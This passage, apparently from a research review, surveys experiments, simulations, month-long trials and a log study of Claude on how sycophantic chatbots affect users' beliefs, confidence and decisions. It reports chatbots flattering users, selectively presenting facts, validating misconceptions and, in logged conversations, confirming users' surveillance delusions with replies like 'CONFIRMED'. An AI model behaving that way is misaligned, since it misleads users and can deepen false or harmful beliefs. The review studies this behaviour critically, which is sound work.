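People using the default assistant found the rule no more often than those whose assistant was instructed to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. People given random examples found the rule five times as often. However, 16 per cent of that group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming group. Even if everyone who dropped out had failed to find the rule, the random-example group's success rate would still be about 25 per cent.

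Batista and Griffiths had predicted that examples contradicting a person's guess would help more than examples confirming it, but the gap of 5.7 points between those groups could easily be chance. One reason may be that a set like 2-8-14 disproves "goes up by two" but suggests "goes up by six". The comparison between random examples and the default was not one of the main predictions, though the gap of 23.6 points is far too large to be chance.

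The default assistant's behaviour here may also have had little to do with approval. After 2-4-6, a set like 8-10-12 is the obvious continuation, and GPT‑5.1 might produce it even without a tendency to please. People using the chatbot instructed to praise them had a slightly higher success rate than those using the default, so praise doesn't seem to have been the problem. As in the third political experiment, the choice of evidence mattered more than the compliments.

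In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested beliefs about a more practical problem. They asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two prediction programs, each with four planted errors, using a different chatbot for each program. One error was that the training data had ten times as many people in one income group as in the other. A program that put everyone in the larger group would be right ten times out of eleven, which a novice could easily mistake for success.

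Before and after each task, the students judged whether a series of statements about it were true or false, so the researchers could score how accurate their beliefs were. A separate language model with access to the solutions inferred each student's misconceptions and passed them to the student's chatbot. One of the two chatbots validated the misconceptions and the other corrected them. Both were meant to behave the same way when a student had no misconceptions.

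With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time following unhelpful advice and ended up with significantly worse programs. Yet 71 per cent of the students said they had noticed no difference between the two chatbots. The students rated both as equally helpful and reliable, so their approval would have been a poor guide to which one had taught them something.

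Every student used both chatbots, so each served as their own comparison, which partly makes up for the small sample. The experiment still exaggerates the difference between the options developers face, because the corrective chatbot had advance information about where its users were likely to go wrong, which an ordinary assistant lacks.

### Advice that moved people the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists commonly study. The decisions, most of which involved real money, included dividing savings between a safe account and the stock market, estimating a tax bill, and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

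Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, a baseline chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, or a more sycophantic version with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Half the chatbots ran on GPT‑4o and half on GPT‑5.2. Conversations lasted about three minutes and opened with an editable message describing the decision and the participant's leaning. Participants then made their choice.

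The baseline chatbot was sycophantic. In all 30 tasks, it agreed with users more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them. Of the considerations it raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention a given argument when that argument favoured the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and about 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the baseline, so the result doesn't depend on using a chatbot with unusually little sycophancy.

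The study measured a chatbot's effect on choices by how much it widened or narrowed the gap between the average choice of people who had leaned one way and that of people who had leaned the other. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The baseline chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, with each side accounting for roughly half of the narrowing. The more sycophantic version changed the gap by −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

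Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the results. While 85 per cent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, 82 per cent predicted that it would then push people further apart. On the measure that best matches the survey's wording, the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.13 standard deviations. Only 10 per cent of the researchers had predicted a narrowing at least that large.

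The estimated effect was a narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was at least marginally significant in only ten of them. Only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, had a marginally significant effect in the other direction. The effect did not clearly differ between moral and non-moral tasks, or between objective and subjective ones.

One possible reason a flattering adviser would moderate people's choices is that even its agreeable replies can include points against what they are leaning towards. In one conversation, a participant was leaning towards signing up for a larger number of paid counting jobs. The chatbot replied that this could boost their earnings, then warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than people expect. The warning may have been news to someone who was thinking mainly about the money. If 62 per cent of considerations support a user's leaning,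 the other 38 per cent don't, and the user is more likely to have overlooked those.

Several findings support this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so people were learning something from it. The chatbot narrowed the gap less in tasks where more of its arguments favoured the user. Of the three measures of sycophancy, flattery was the weakest predictor of the effect. People may also have learned to discount an assistant's enthusiasm, as employers discount good grades when everyone gets them, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

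Other explanations fit the data less well. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but it should have narrowed it more if obvious flattery backfired and made people reconsider, as about a tenth of the experts thought it would. The effect was no larger in tasks that took more time, which counts against the idea that the chatbot simply made people think for longer. People's errors also fell, which counts against the idea that it muddled them. More careless answers could have narrowed the gap, because someone at the end of a scale can only drift towards the middle, but they would also have increased errors.

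People became more confident in their choices even as those choices became more moderate. Confidence rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 on the others. The increase on tasks with a correct answer was at least partly justified, because accuracy also improved. As in the number game, but to a lesser degree, the more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence further and seemed to reduce errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

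### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | People | Subject | Comparison condition | Chatbot with instructions to agree or confirm | Default or baseline assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, three experiments | 3,285 | Political topics | Chat about pets; disagreeable chatbot | Extremity +2.68 points, certainty +4.04 | No significant increase in extremity |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflicts | 1,605 | Other people's quarrels | Reply that took the other side | Feeling right +2.07 and +1.55 | Not tested |
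| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 | Participants' own quarrels | Chatbot that pushed back | Feeling right +1.03 | Not tested |
| Batista and Griffiths | 557 | Hidden number rule | Chatbot giving random examples (29.5% found the rule) | 8.4% found the rule | 5.9% found the rule |
| Bo and colleagues | 24 | Repairing a program | Chatbot that corrected mistakes | Fewer misconceptions corrected | Not tested |
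| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | 30 decisions | No chatbot | Gap between the two sides −0.03 SD (not significant) | Gap −0.22 SD |

### Why do the results differ?

Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from what the chatbots were compared with. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left people about 0.18 standard deviations further apart, and could have reported that sycophancy polarises. Their comparison with a group that had no chatbot showed that the baseline conversation brought people closer together and that the extra sycophancy cancelled most of this benefit. The experiments on personal conflicts and on novices compared only two chatbots, so they could detect harm from agreement but not any benefit from having the conversation at all.

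In the political experiments, the gap in extremity between the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots was 4.96 points. Only 2.68 of those came from agreement, and the rest came from the disagreeable chatbot. We don't know the equivalent split for the quarrels. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a design that would let us measure it. It includes a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives without taking sides and, in two of its studies, a challenging one as well.

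The comparison condition may also explain why studies disagree about whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots. Rathje and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues, found that they do. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The earlier experiments compared agreement with opposition, while Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline already agreed with users a good deal. People may well like the amount of agreement that current assistants already provide.

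Whether the chatbot was instructed to agree explains only some of the remaining variation. In politics, the instructed chatbot affected how extreme people's views were, while the default one had no clear effect. The instructed chatbot was also worse in the 30 decisions. But in the number game, the default assistant was as unhelpful as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. And in the live chats about real quarrels, Cheng and colleagues' instructed chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial assistants did at the time, so it was realistic by that standard.

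What the chatbot adds to the user's own knowledge seems to matter more. In the number game, the examples were the only new evidence anyone had, and the default assistant chose them badly. In the 30 decisions, people faced an unfamiliar problem, and even a biased selection of arguments included things they hadn't thought of. On gun control, most Americans have already heard the main arguments on both sides, so a default assistant may have had little to add. This would explain all three results for default assistants, but it is a guess made after seeing them. A test would use the same chatbots on all three kinds of question.

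Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured choices, and people can change what they do without changing what they believe. They also asked how sure people were that the right decision was on the side they had first leaned towards. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between the two sides on this question by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could be chance. The moderating effect is therefore well established for choices but much less so for beliefs. *Rating our certainty* found that asking people to rate their confidence can itself push subjective attitudes apart, which is a problem for the political results. Random assignment keeps this from creating a false difference between groups, but the ratings might still change the size of a real one.

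Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more damage where a person's identity or ego is at stake. Their moral tasks showed the same pattern as the others, but sending part of $3 to a stranger is very different from deciding whether to apologise to a sister. In a decision like that, the facts come almost entirely from the user, and the assistant has no independent knowledge to put in the other 38 per cent.

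However, the Financial Times' data editor argues that AI tends to draw people towards mainstream opinion and expert judgement, according to Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026). This is plausible for topics such as vaccines or tax, where a mainstream opinion exists, but experts have no consensus view on who started a particular family argument. None of these experiments compared a default assistant with no assistant for people in the middle of such an argument.

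## Do the effects build up over repeated use?

The experiments described so far measured effects within minutes of a single conversation. Regular users come back, often with the same worry, and small effects could add up or fade. In theory, repeated agreement can take a sensible person from a faint suspicion to near certainty. In trials lasting three or four weeks, people came to treat a warm or agreeable chatbot more like a friend, but in the one trial that tracked certainty, an agreeable chatbot made them no surer of their views than a neutral one did. No trial followed one belief through many conversations, so the theory is still largely untested.

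### Five confirmations

Suppose Marta hears that her supplement also prevents colds, and gives this a 10 per cent chance of being true. On five evenings she tells the assistant that she is starting to believe it, and each time the assistant agrees. She assumes that an honest adviser would confirm the claim 75 per cent of the time if it were true and 25 per cent of the time if it were false. Each confirmation is then three times likelier if the claim is true, so by Bayes' rule she should triple her odds every evening. They start at 1 to 9, and after five evenings they are

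(1/9) × 3⁵ = 27,

or 27 to 1, which is a probability of 96 per cent.

If she suspects that half of the assistant's replies are automatic agreement, she would expect a confirmation 87.5 per cent of the time if the claim were true (all of the automatic replies and three quarters of the honest ones) and 62.5 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.4, down from 3, but five confirmations still raise her belief from 10 to 37 per cent. If the assistant would have agreed whatever the facts were, her belief should have stayed at 10 per cent.

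A user's suspicion protects her much better if she revises it in light of the assistant's replies. Suppose she starts out thinking the assistant is equally likely to be honest or a pure yes-man. A yes-man always confirms what she believes, while an honest adviser rarely does so five times in a row, so each new confirmation makes her more suspicious of the assistant.

| What Marta assumes about the assistant | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 confirmations |
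|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is always honest | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| Half of its replies are automatic agreement | 10% | 13% | 18% | 23% | 30% | 37% |
| It is either honest or a yes-man | 10% | 13% | 14% | 13% | 13% | 12% |

In the last row, Marta is about 98 per cent sure by the fifth evening that the assistant agrees with her whatever she says. All the numbers are invented. Even the first row gives too much weight to an honest assistant's replies, because it treats five replies from the same model as independent evidence. If the model gets the research on colds wrong one day, it will probably get it wrong the next day too.

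### A simulated user and a simulated bot

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ran this process over much longer conversations. They wanted to explain reports of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish ideas after long exchanges with a chatbot.

The simulated user starts out 50 per cent sure that vaccines are safe and 50 per cent sure that they are dangerous. In the simulation, they are safe. In each round she voices one of the two views at random, weighted by her belief, so if she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70 per cent chance of saying so. The bot then privately draws two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards the truth. If it replies impartially, it reports one of the two at random. If it replies sycophantically, it reports whichever best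 supports the view she has just voiced, or invents a fact if neither supports it. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she needs twelve more replies pointing to danger than to safety to become 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous. Chandra and colleagues call reaching this level of certainty a catastrophic delusional spiral. They varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 per cent and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting.

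The naive user believes that every reply is impartial. When all the replies are sycophantic, she spirals half the time, according to Chandra and colleagues. This happens because the bot passes on no information about vaccines and amplifies whichever view she happens to lean towards early on. The other figures below are calculated directly from their settings.

| Bot, talking to a naive user | Share who become 99% sure of the falsehood |
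|---|---|
| Always impartial | Under 1% |
| Always sycophantic, but limited to true facts | About 15% |
| Always inventing at random, whatever the user thinks | About 23% |
| Always sycophantic, inventing where necessary | 50% |

The bot that invents at random is a useful control. It misleads many users simply because they trust a worthless source, so sycophancy doesn't account for all of the 50 per cent. Sycophantic inventions still do more damage at every setting, because they agree with what the user has said, while random ones point to safety as often as to danger whatever she says.

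Even when only 10 per cent of a bot's replies were sycophantic, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that 50 to 70 per cent of leading models' replies were sycophantic in 2025. At 60 per cent, the calculation gives a spiral rate of about 36 per cent. The 50 to 70 per cent estimate is probably too high for the least sycophantic assistants of 2026, since the Meta study found much lower failure rates for some models.

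Preventing a sycophantic bot from making things up reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. When the naive user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial bot gives her a fact that supports this 40 per cent of the time. A sycophantic bot restricted to the truth can choose between two facts, and at least one of them supports her view 64 per cent of the time. A user who leans the wrong way therefore hears more facts for her side than against it. An assistant that cites a genuine source for every statement could have the same effect.

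### Does it help to know about sycophancy?

The other kind of simulated user knows that the bot may be sycophantic and exactly how a sycophantic reply works, but not how often the bot gives one. She estimates this as she goes along, much as Marta did in the last row of the first table. She spirals far less often than the naive user, but her rate is still significantly above the impartial baseline when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies are sycophantic. Her rate falls once the share passes 60 per cent, because the bot then agrees so often that she can tell it is sycophantic.

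A sycophantic bot limited to true facts misleads this informed user more often than one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them, and the percentages support this. A fully sycophantic bot that invents facts agrees with her in every round and changes sides whenever she does, so she soon notices. The bot limited to true facts has to contradict her in 36 per cent of the rounds in which she says "dangerous", because both of its facts point to safety. This makes it look much like an honest source that happens to agree with her.

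However, a general property of Bayesian reasoning keeps the informed user's risk small. If someone starts out 50 per cent sure of a claim and is right about how her source might behave, she can become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over all the kinds of bot she considered possible. The paper's title is a little misleading, because the user who spirals half the time is reasoning perfectly from a false assumption about the bot, and correcting that assumption removes most of the risk. Chandra and colleagues reply that a small rate can still mean many people, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million.

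Real people who learn about sycophancy may not behave like the informed user either. She makes the best possible use of her suspicion, but some people in earlier studies noticed that a chatbot was flattering them and didn't mind.

### What the simulation assumes

No real users took part, and Chandra and colleagues chose the settings because they seemed plausible. The actual rates depend on those settings, but the paper reports that the overall pattern doesn't change much with them.

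The simulation's results depend especially on where the user starts. A user who begins about 10 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in roughly one round out of ten. In the other nine she says they are safe, and the bot agrees. Even with a bot that always agrees and freely makes things up, fewer than one such user in 1,000 would spiral, and the rest would end up surer of the truth than the evidence warranted. Marta went from 10 per cent to 96 only because she raised the same unlikely idea every evening. People with a nagging suspicion may well do the same, since they have little reason to ask an assistant about things that aren't bothering them. The simulation doesn't show which pattern is more common.

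The simulated user also has no other source of information. Every fact she hears is new and independent of the last, whereas a real assistant soon starts to repeat itself. She updates fully on every reply, though many people would give little weight to the twentieth confirmation. These assumptions mostly make spirals more likely, but the model also leaves out wishful thinking, which would push the user's beliefs in the same direction as the bot does.

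Like the proof by Batista and Griffiths, the simulation shows that agreement can mislead a careful reasoner. Trials with people are needed to measure how often this happens.

### Three weeks of personal advice

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, reports the only one of these trials that randomly varied sycophancy itself. The trial is one of a set of five studies with 3,075 participants in total, which used GPT‑4o wherever a chatbot was involved. Its comparison with a neutral chatbot is unusually good. Chatbots tend to agree with users even without being told to, so the researchers used a second model call to remove the validating language from each of the neutral version's replies.

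In the first study, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from someone close or from an AI. They valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) more from a person, but had no clear preference about where practical information came from. In the second study, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher on emotional support (0.54) and recognition (0.73), the two kinds of support the first group had valued more from a person, but no higher on information.

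In the third study, 592 people predicted how a later conversation with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to work slightly harder to be understood (0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). This could affect beliefs even though it isn't a belief about the problem. If Marta feels she has talked about her cough enough, she may never mention it to the pharmacist.

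In the fourth study, the trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose from 16 topics, all involving a questionable decision, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that the chatbot's agreement could do some harm.

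| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with the neutral one |
|---|---|
| Gap between inclination to ask close friends and family for advice and inclination to ask the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
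| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (d = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference (d = 0.06) |
| Certainty about one's own perspective | No significant difference |

Both significant effects are small, and the one on social satisfaction needs replicating because it came from an exploratory measure. People who used the sycophantic chatbot also found it more helpful and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice.

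The trial's null results were on the outcomes closest to belief. With about 340 people in each group, it would probably have detected effects on humility or self-rating much larger than 0.2. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, a single agreeable conversation raised self-ratings, but three weeks of agreement in this trial didn't, at least compared with neutrality. The sycophantic group were surer of their perspectives than the challenging group, but no surer than the neutral one. This looks like the pattern in the previous section, where part of the apparent effect of agreement came from comparing it with criticism.

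An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also supports this reading. In it, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a chatbot in a single conversation. The sycophantic chatbot made them no more likely than the neutral one to blame the other person, and no worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so both results could be true, but pushback now looks like a more important part of the gap they found.

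The effects also showed little sign of building up. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and persisted for the three weeks. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly from session to session. The only session measure that rose was how understood people felt by the chatbot, and it rose faster with the sycophantic version.

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent in an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who trained a model on these choices would be rewarding agreement without any evidence that users thought the advice was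 better.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). The 981 people in the analysis used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics they were given or anything they liked.

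The trial measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four, but this may be because lonelier people talked to it more. The trial didn't measure beliefs about the topics people discussed. It also didn't vary how much the chatbot agreed with people, and everyone had a chatbot, so it can't isolate the effect of optimising for approval.

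Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, returned to the same trial to ask whom people would choose to talk to about personal matters. Participants could choose both AI and a human. Over the month, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and by 9.5 among those free to talk about anything, but hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

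People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to prefer AI at the end. But Shi and colleagues didn't randomise validation, and people who bring more troubles to a chatbot will receive more validation.

Dropout may also have biased these figures. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 (39 per cent) remained in the analysis. The researchers excluded hundreds for missing surveys or daily tasks, and others for using the chatbot too little. Among those who remained, 31.6 per cent of the personal-topics group had preferred AI before the month began, compared with 20.2 per cent of the impersonal group. If the groups were of similar size, chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. The conditions may have led different kinds of people to drop out, in which case random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting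 preferences, but this doesn't correct for any differences they didn't measure.

In separate experiments, people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the chatbot would choose AI next time, against 45.5 per cent of the others. One short conversation therefore made a difference of nearly 25 points, while a month of daily conversations moved preferences by about 7. The questions differed, because only the short experiments specified a stranger as the alternative. Still, if the effects simply added up from day to day, we would expect the month of conversations to produce the larger change.

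### Warmer and colder versions of one model

A third trial did find a belief that changed over a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a Meta model, Llama‑3.1‑70B, to make it more or less inclined to behave like a friend. They used five settings, from cold and formal to very warm. The 2,028 British adults in the trial were asked to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either emotional matters or British politics. Half of the versions had access to summaries of the person's earlier conversations.

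Warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score on standard tests rose from 36.9 per cent at a setting slightly colder than any in the trial to 88.6 per cent at one slightly warmer than any in the trial. But the warm versions also joked, claimed to have feelings and described experiences they couldn't have had, so the trial can't isolate the effect of sycophancy.

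After a month, people who had used the warm versions believed more strongly that AI systems are really conscious, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a parallel group of 1,506 people who had only one session, Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference (0.9 points). They conclude that the belief takes repeated exposure to form. But the month-long group answered straight after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered a month after theirs, so a single session may have had an effect that wore off. People also weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other. And a chatbot that talks about its feelings gives people a direct reason to think it has some, which is different from agreeing with what they already thought.

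Participants in the political half rated their support for an issue before and after each conversation, which is closer to what a study of sycophancy would need. However, the chatbot always argued for the proposal under discussion, whatever the participant thought, and the paper's main results don't include the ratings.

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Each week they also became sadder that the conversations were over, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers who collect preferences after one sitting will overestimate how much people go on liking warm behaviour. The 54.6 per cent who picked the sycophantic chatbot after three exchanges may likewise overstate its lasting appeal, although Ibrahim and colleagues' participants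 kept rating their sycophantic chatbot more highly for three weeks.

### Have the trials tested the models?

| Trial | Length | What the researchers varied | Who completed it or entered the analysis | Beliefs measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks, 12 sessions | Agreement, neutrality, challenge, no chatbot | 84% of those with a chatbot completed all sessions | Certainty about own perspective, views of oneself |
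| OpenAI and MIT | 4 weeks, daily | Voice or text, topic | 39% of those enrolled entered the analysis | None about the topics discussed |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks, every weekday | Warmth, topic, memory | 91% of those who had a first session completed the last | AI consciousness, support for political issues |

The certainty result comes closest to testing the model, and it doesn't support it. In the simulation, a naive user who starts at 50 per cent is 94 per cent sure after seven supportive replies in a row. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants had at least seven turns with a chatbot built to support them, but were no surer than people who had talked to a neutral one. Real people evidently don't treat each friendly reply as new evidence. Perhaps they already discount flattery, or perhaps they don't count anything a chatbot says about their own friendship as evidence.

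However, the trial tested only one conversation at a time. In a spiral, a person keeps returning to the same belief, as Marta did on five evenings, but the trial's design encouraged people to change topics. With 16 topics and 12 sessions, someone could discuss a new dilemma every time. The researchers also wiped the chat history after each conversation, so the chatbot couldn't resume an earlier discussion of a theory. Outside a trial, people choose their own subjects and can return to one for months, and an assistant with memory may bring it up first.

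Kirk and colleagues randomised whether the chatbot had memory. People noticed the difference, rating its recall at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. But memory had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, or on their wellbeing, and it only slightly increased how conscious AI seemed to them. This is some evidence that memory doesn't greatly increase attachment. It doesn't show whether memory helps a false belief to grow, because the paper reports no belief that a person brought to the chatbot and kept returning to.

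Beliefs can also grow stronger outside the conversation, when people act on them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised models, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. If Marta takes her supplement all winter because the assistant agreed with her, and happens to have an easy winter, that will feel like independent proof. The models of repeated agreement leave out this effect, as well as people's judgement of the reasons they are given. According to the same paper, Landes and colleagues found that people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

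It is also unclear how long the effect of one conversation lasts, and effects that fade between sessions are less likely to build up. The best evidence comes from research on reducing political hostility. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) followed people for longer than the usual two weeks after they talked to an AI that defied their expectations about partisans, and concluded that the effects weren't merely transient. It still suggests that a durable change may require repeated exposure. An agreeable assistant might produce lasting effects more easily, since it reinforces a view that the rest of the person's life presumably also supports, but nobody seems to have measured this.

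The trials were also designed to detect changes in averages, which can hide spirals that run in opposite directions. Rare spirals would be even harder to find. If one person in 200 spirals, an arm of 340 people would contain one or two of them, and they might drop out before the end because someone absorbed in a new belief may lose interest in finishing surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their groups, which supports the comparison of averages but offers much less reassurance that one or two people who were spiralling would have stayed in the trial.

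## What can conversation logs show about belief?

Conversation logs, the stored records of what users typed and how the assistant replied, are large enough to include events too rare for a trial to detect. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, fewer than one in 1,000 seemed to carry a severe risk of distorting what the user believed. Logs are good evidence of how an assistant behaves, but weak evidence of how anyone's beliefs changed, because all they record of users is what they typed.

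### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three problems: the assistant distorting the user's picture of reality, the user handing moral judgements over to the assistant, and the user handing over personal decisions. The first is the closest to belief change.

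The researchers had language models, rather than people, read these conversations. They followed the approach of Clio, a tool for analysing logs without exposing users' private messages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as ordinary technical help. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these for severity and wrote short descriptions of what the user and the assistant had done. An algorithm grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

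The ratings for reality distortion had four levels. The examples below come from the instructions that the researchers gave to Claude.

| Rating | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and admits uncertainty | Tells someone with headaches that a brain tumour is an unlikely cause, and recommends a doctor |
| Mild | Lets a questionable claim pass | Says there has been "a lot of debate" about whether 5G towers cause COVID |
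| Moderate | Validates a questionable belief without adequate caution | Agrees that a neighbour is probably spying through a flickering television |
| Severe | Confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts | Tells someone about to bet their savings on moon phases that they may have "a genuine edge" |

These ratings cover *potential* distortion, where a conversation could leave someone with a false belief, whether or not it did. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Claude also looked for *actualised* distortion, meaning signs in the text that the user had adopted the belief, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or reporting having acted on the idea.

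Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and actualised reality distortion in 0.048 per cent, or about one in 2,100. Some of the actualised cases may have had only moderate potential, so the ratio of the two figures, 63 per cent, is not the share of severe conversations that changed someone's mind. Sharma and colleagues grouped about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If these were all the conversations with such potential, roughly one in ten showed signs that the user had adopted the belief.

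Press reports have blurred the distinction between risk and outcome. Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reported that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", although the article later mentions that the study measured the potential for it.

### What the flagged conversations have in common

Personal topics carried much more risk than technical ones. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, as did about 5 per cent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use, was below 1 per cent. The 8 per cent includes conversations in which people repeatedly asked Claude to write their messages to a partner, so it isn't a rate of false belief.

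Assistants distorted reality most often through sycophantic validation, and next most often through false precision, meaning exact answers about things they couldn't know. Outright invention was rarer. The distortions were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which an assistant can't check. In one group of severe conversations, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that people were spying on the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations typically ran to 30, 50 or more turns, and the users' theories grew more elaborate as the conversations continued.

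Most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential escalated as the user sought validation, got it and built on it. This looks a lot like the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated. However, the rating instructions make this pattern more likely to appear. Claude is instructed to give a higher rating when the assistant agrees repeatedly and the user doesn't object, so conversations in which people argued back were less likely to be included. The rarity of invented facts is more informative, because Claude is also instructed to rate those as severe.

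The estimates of how common each pattern was are also rougher than they look, because Claude based them on 132 group summaries instead of the individual conversations. During development, the researchers found that summaries weren't always accurate accounts of the transcripts.

### How many of the flags are right?

Rare events are hard to count even with a good classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. In an invented example, 0.05 per cent of conversations distort a user's beliefs, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 450 of the 500 real cases and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 999,500. Only about 31 per cent of its flags would be correct, and the share of conversations flagged would be nearly three times the true rate.

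The appendix to *Who's in Charge?* describes several checks on the real classifier. In one, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the problems above and four for related factors such as how vulnerable the user seemed. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74 per cent of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96 per cent, which shows that it and the person applied the scales in broadly the same way. But the researchers had deliberately included many conversations that an earlier classifier rated severe, so the check can't show how often Claude raises false alarms in ordinary use.

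Claude rated only 0.076 per cent of conversations as severe for reality distortion, so false alarms can't have exceeded 0.076 per cent of all conversations, which is lower than in the invented example. The share of severe ratings that were right could still vary widely. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of all conversations, 87 per cent of its severe ratings were right, but if it wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent, only 34 per cent were.

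Rating errors of just one level can also change the severe rate substantially. If about 0.4 per cent of conversations were moderate and Claude rated a tenth of those as severe, these errors would make up more than half of the conversations rated severe.

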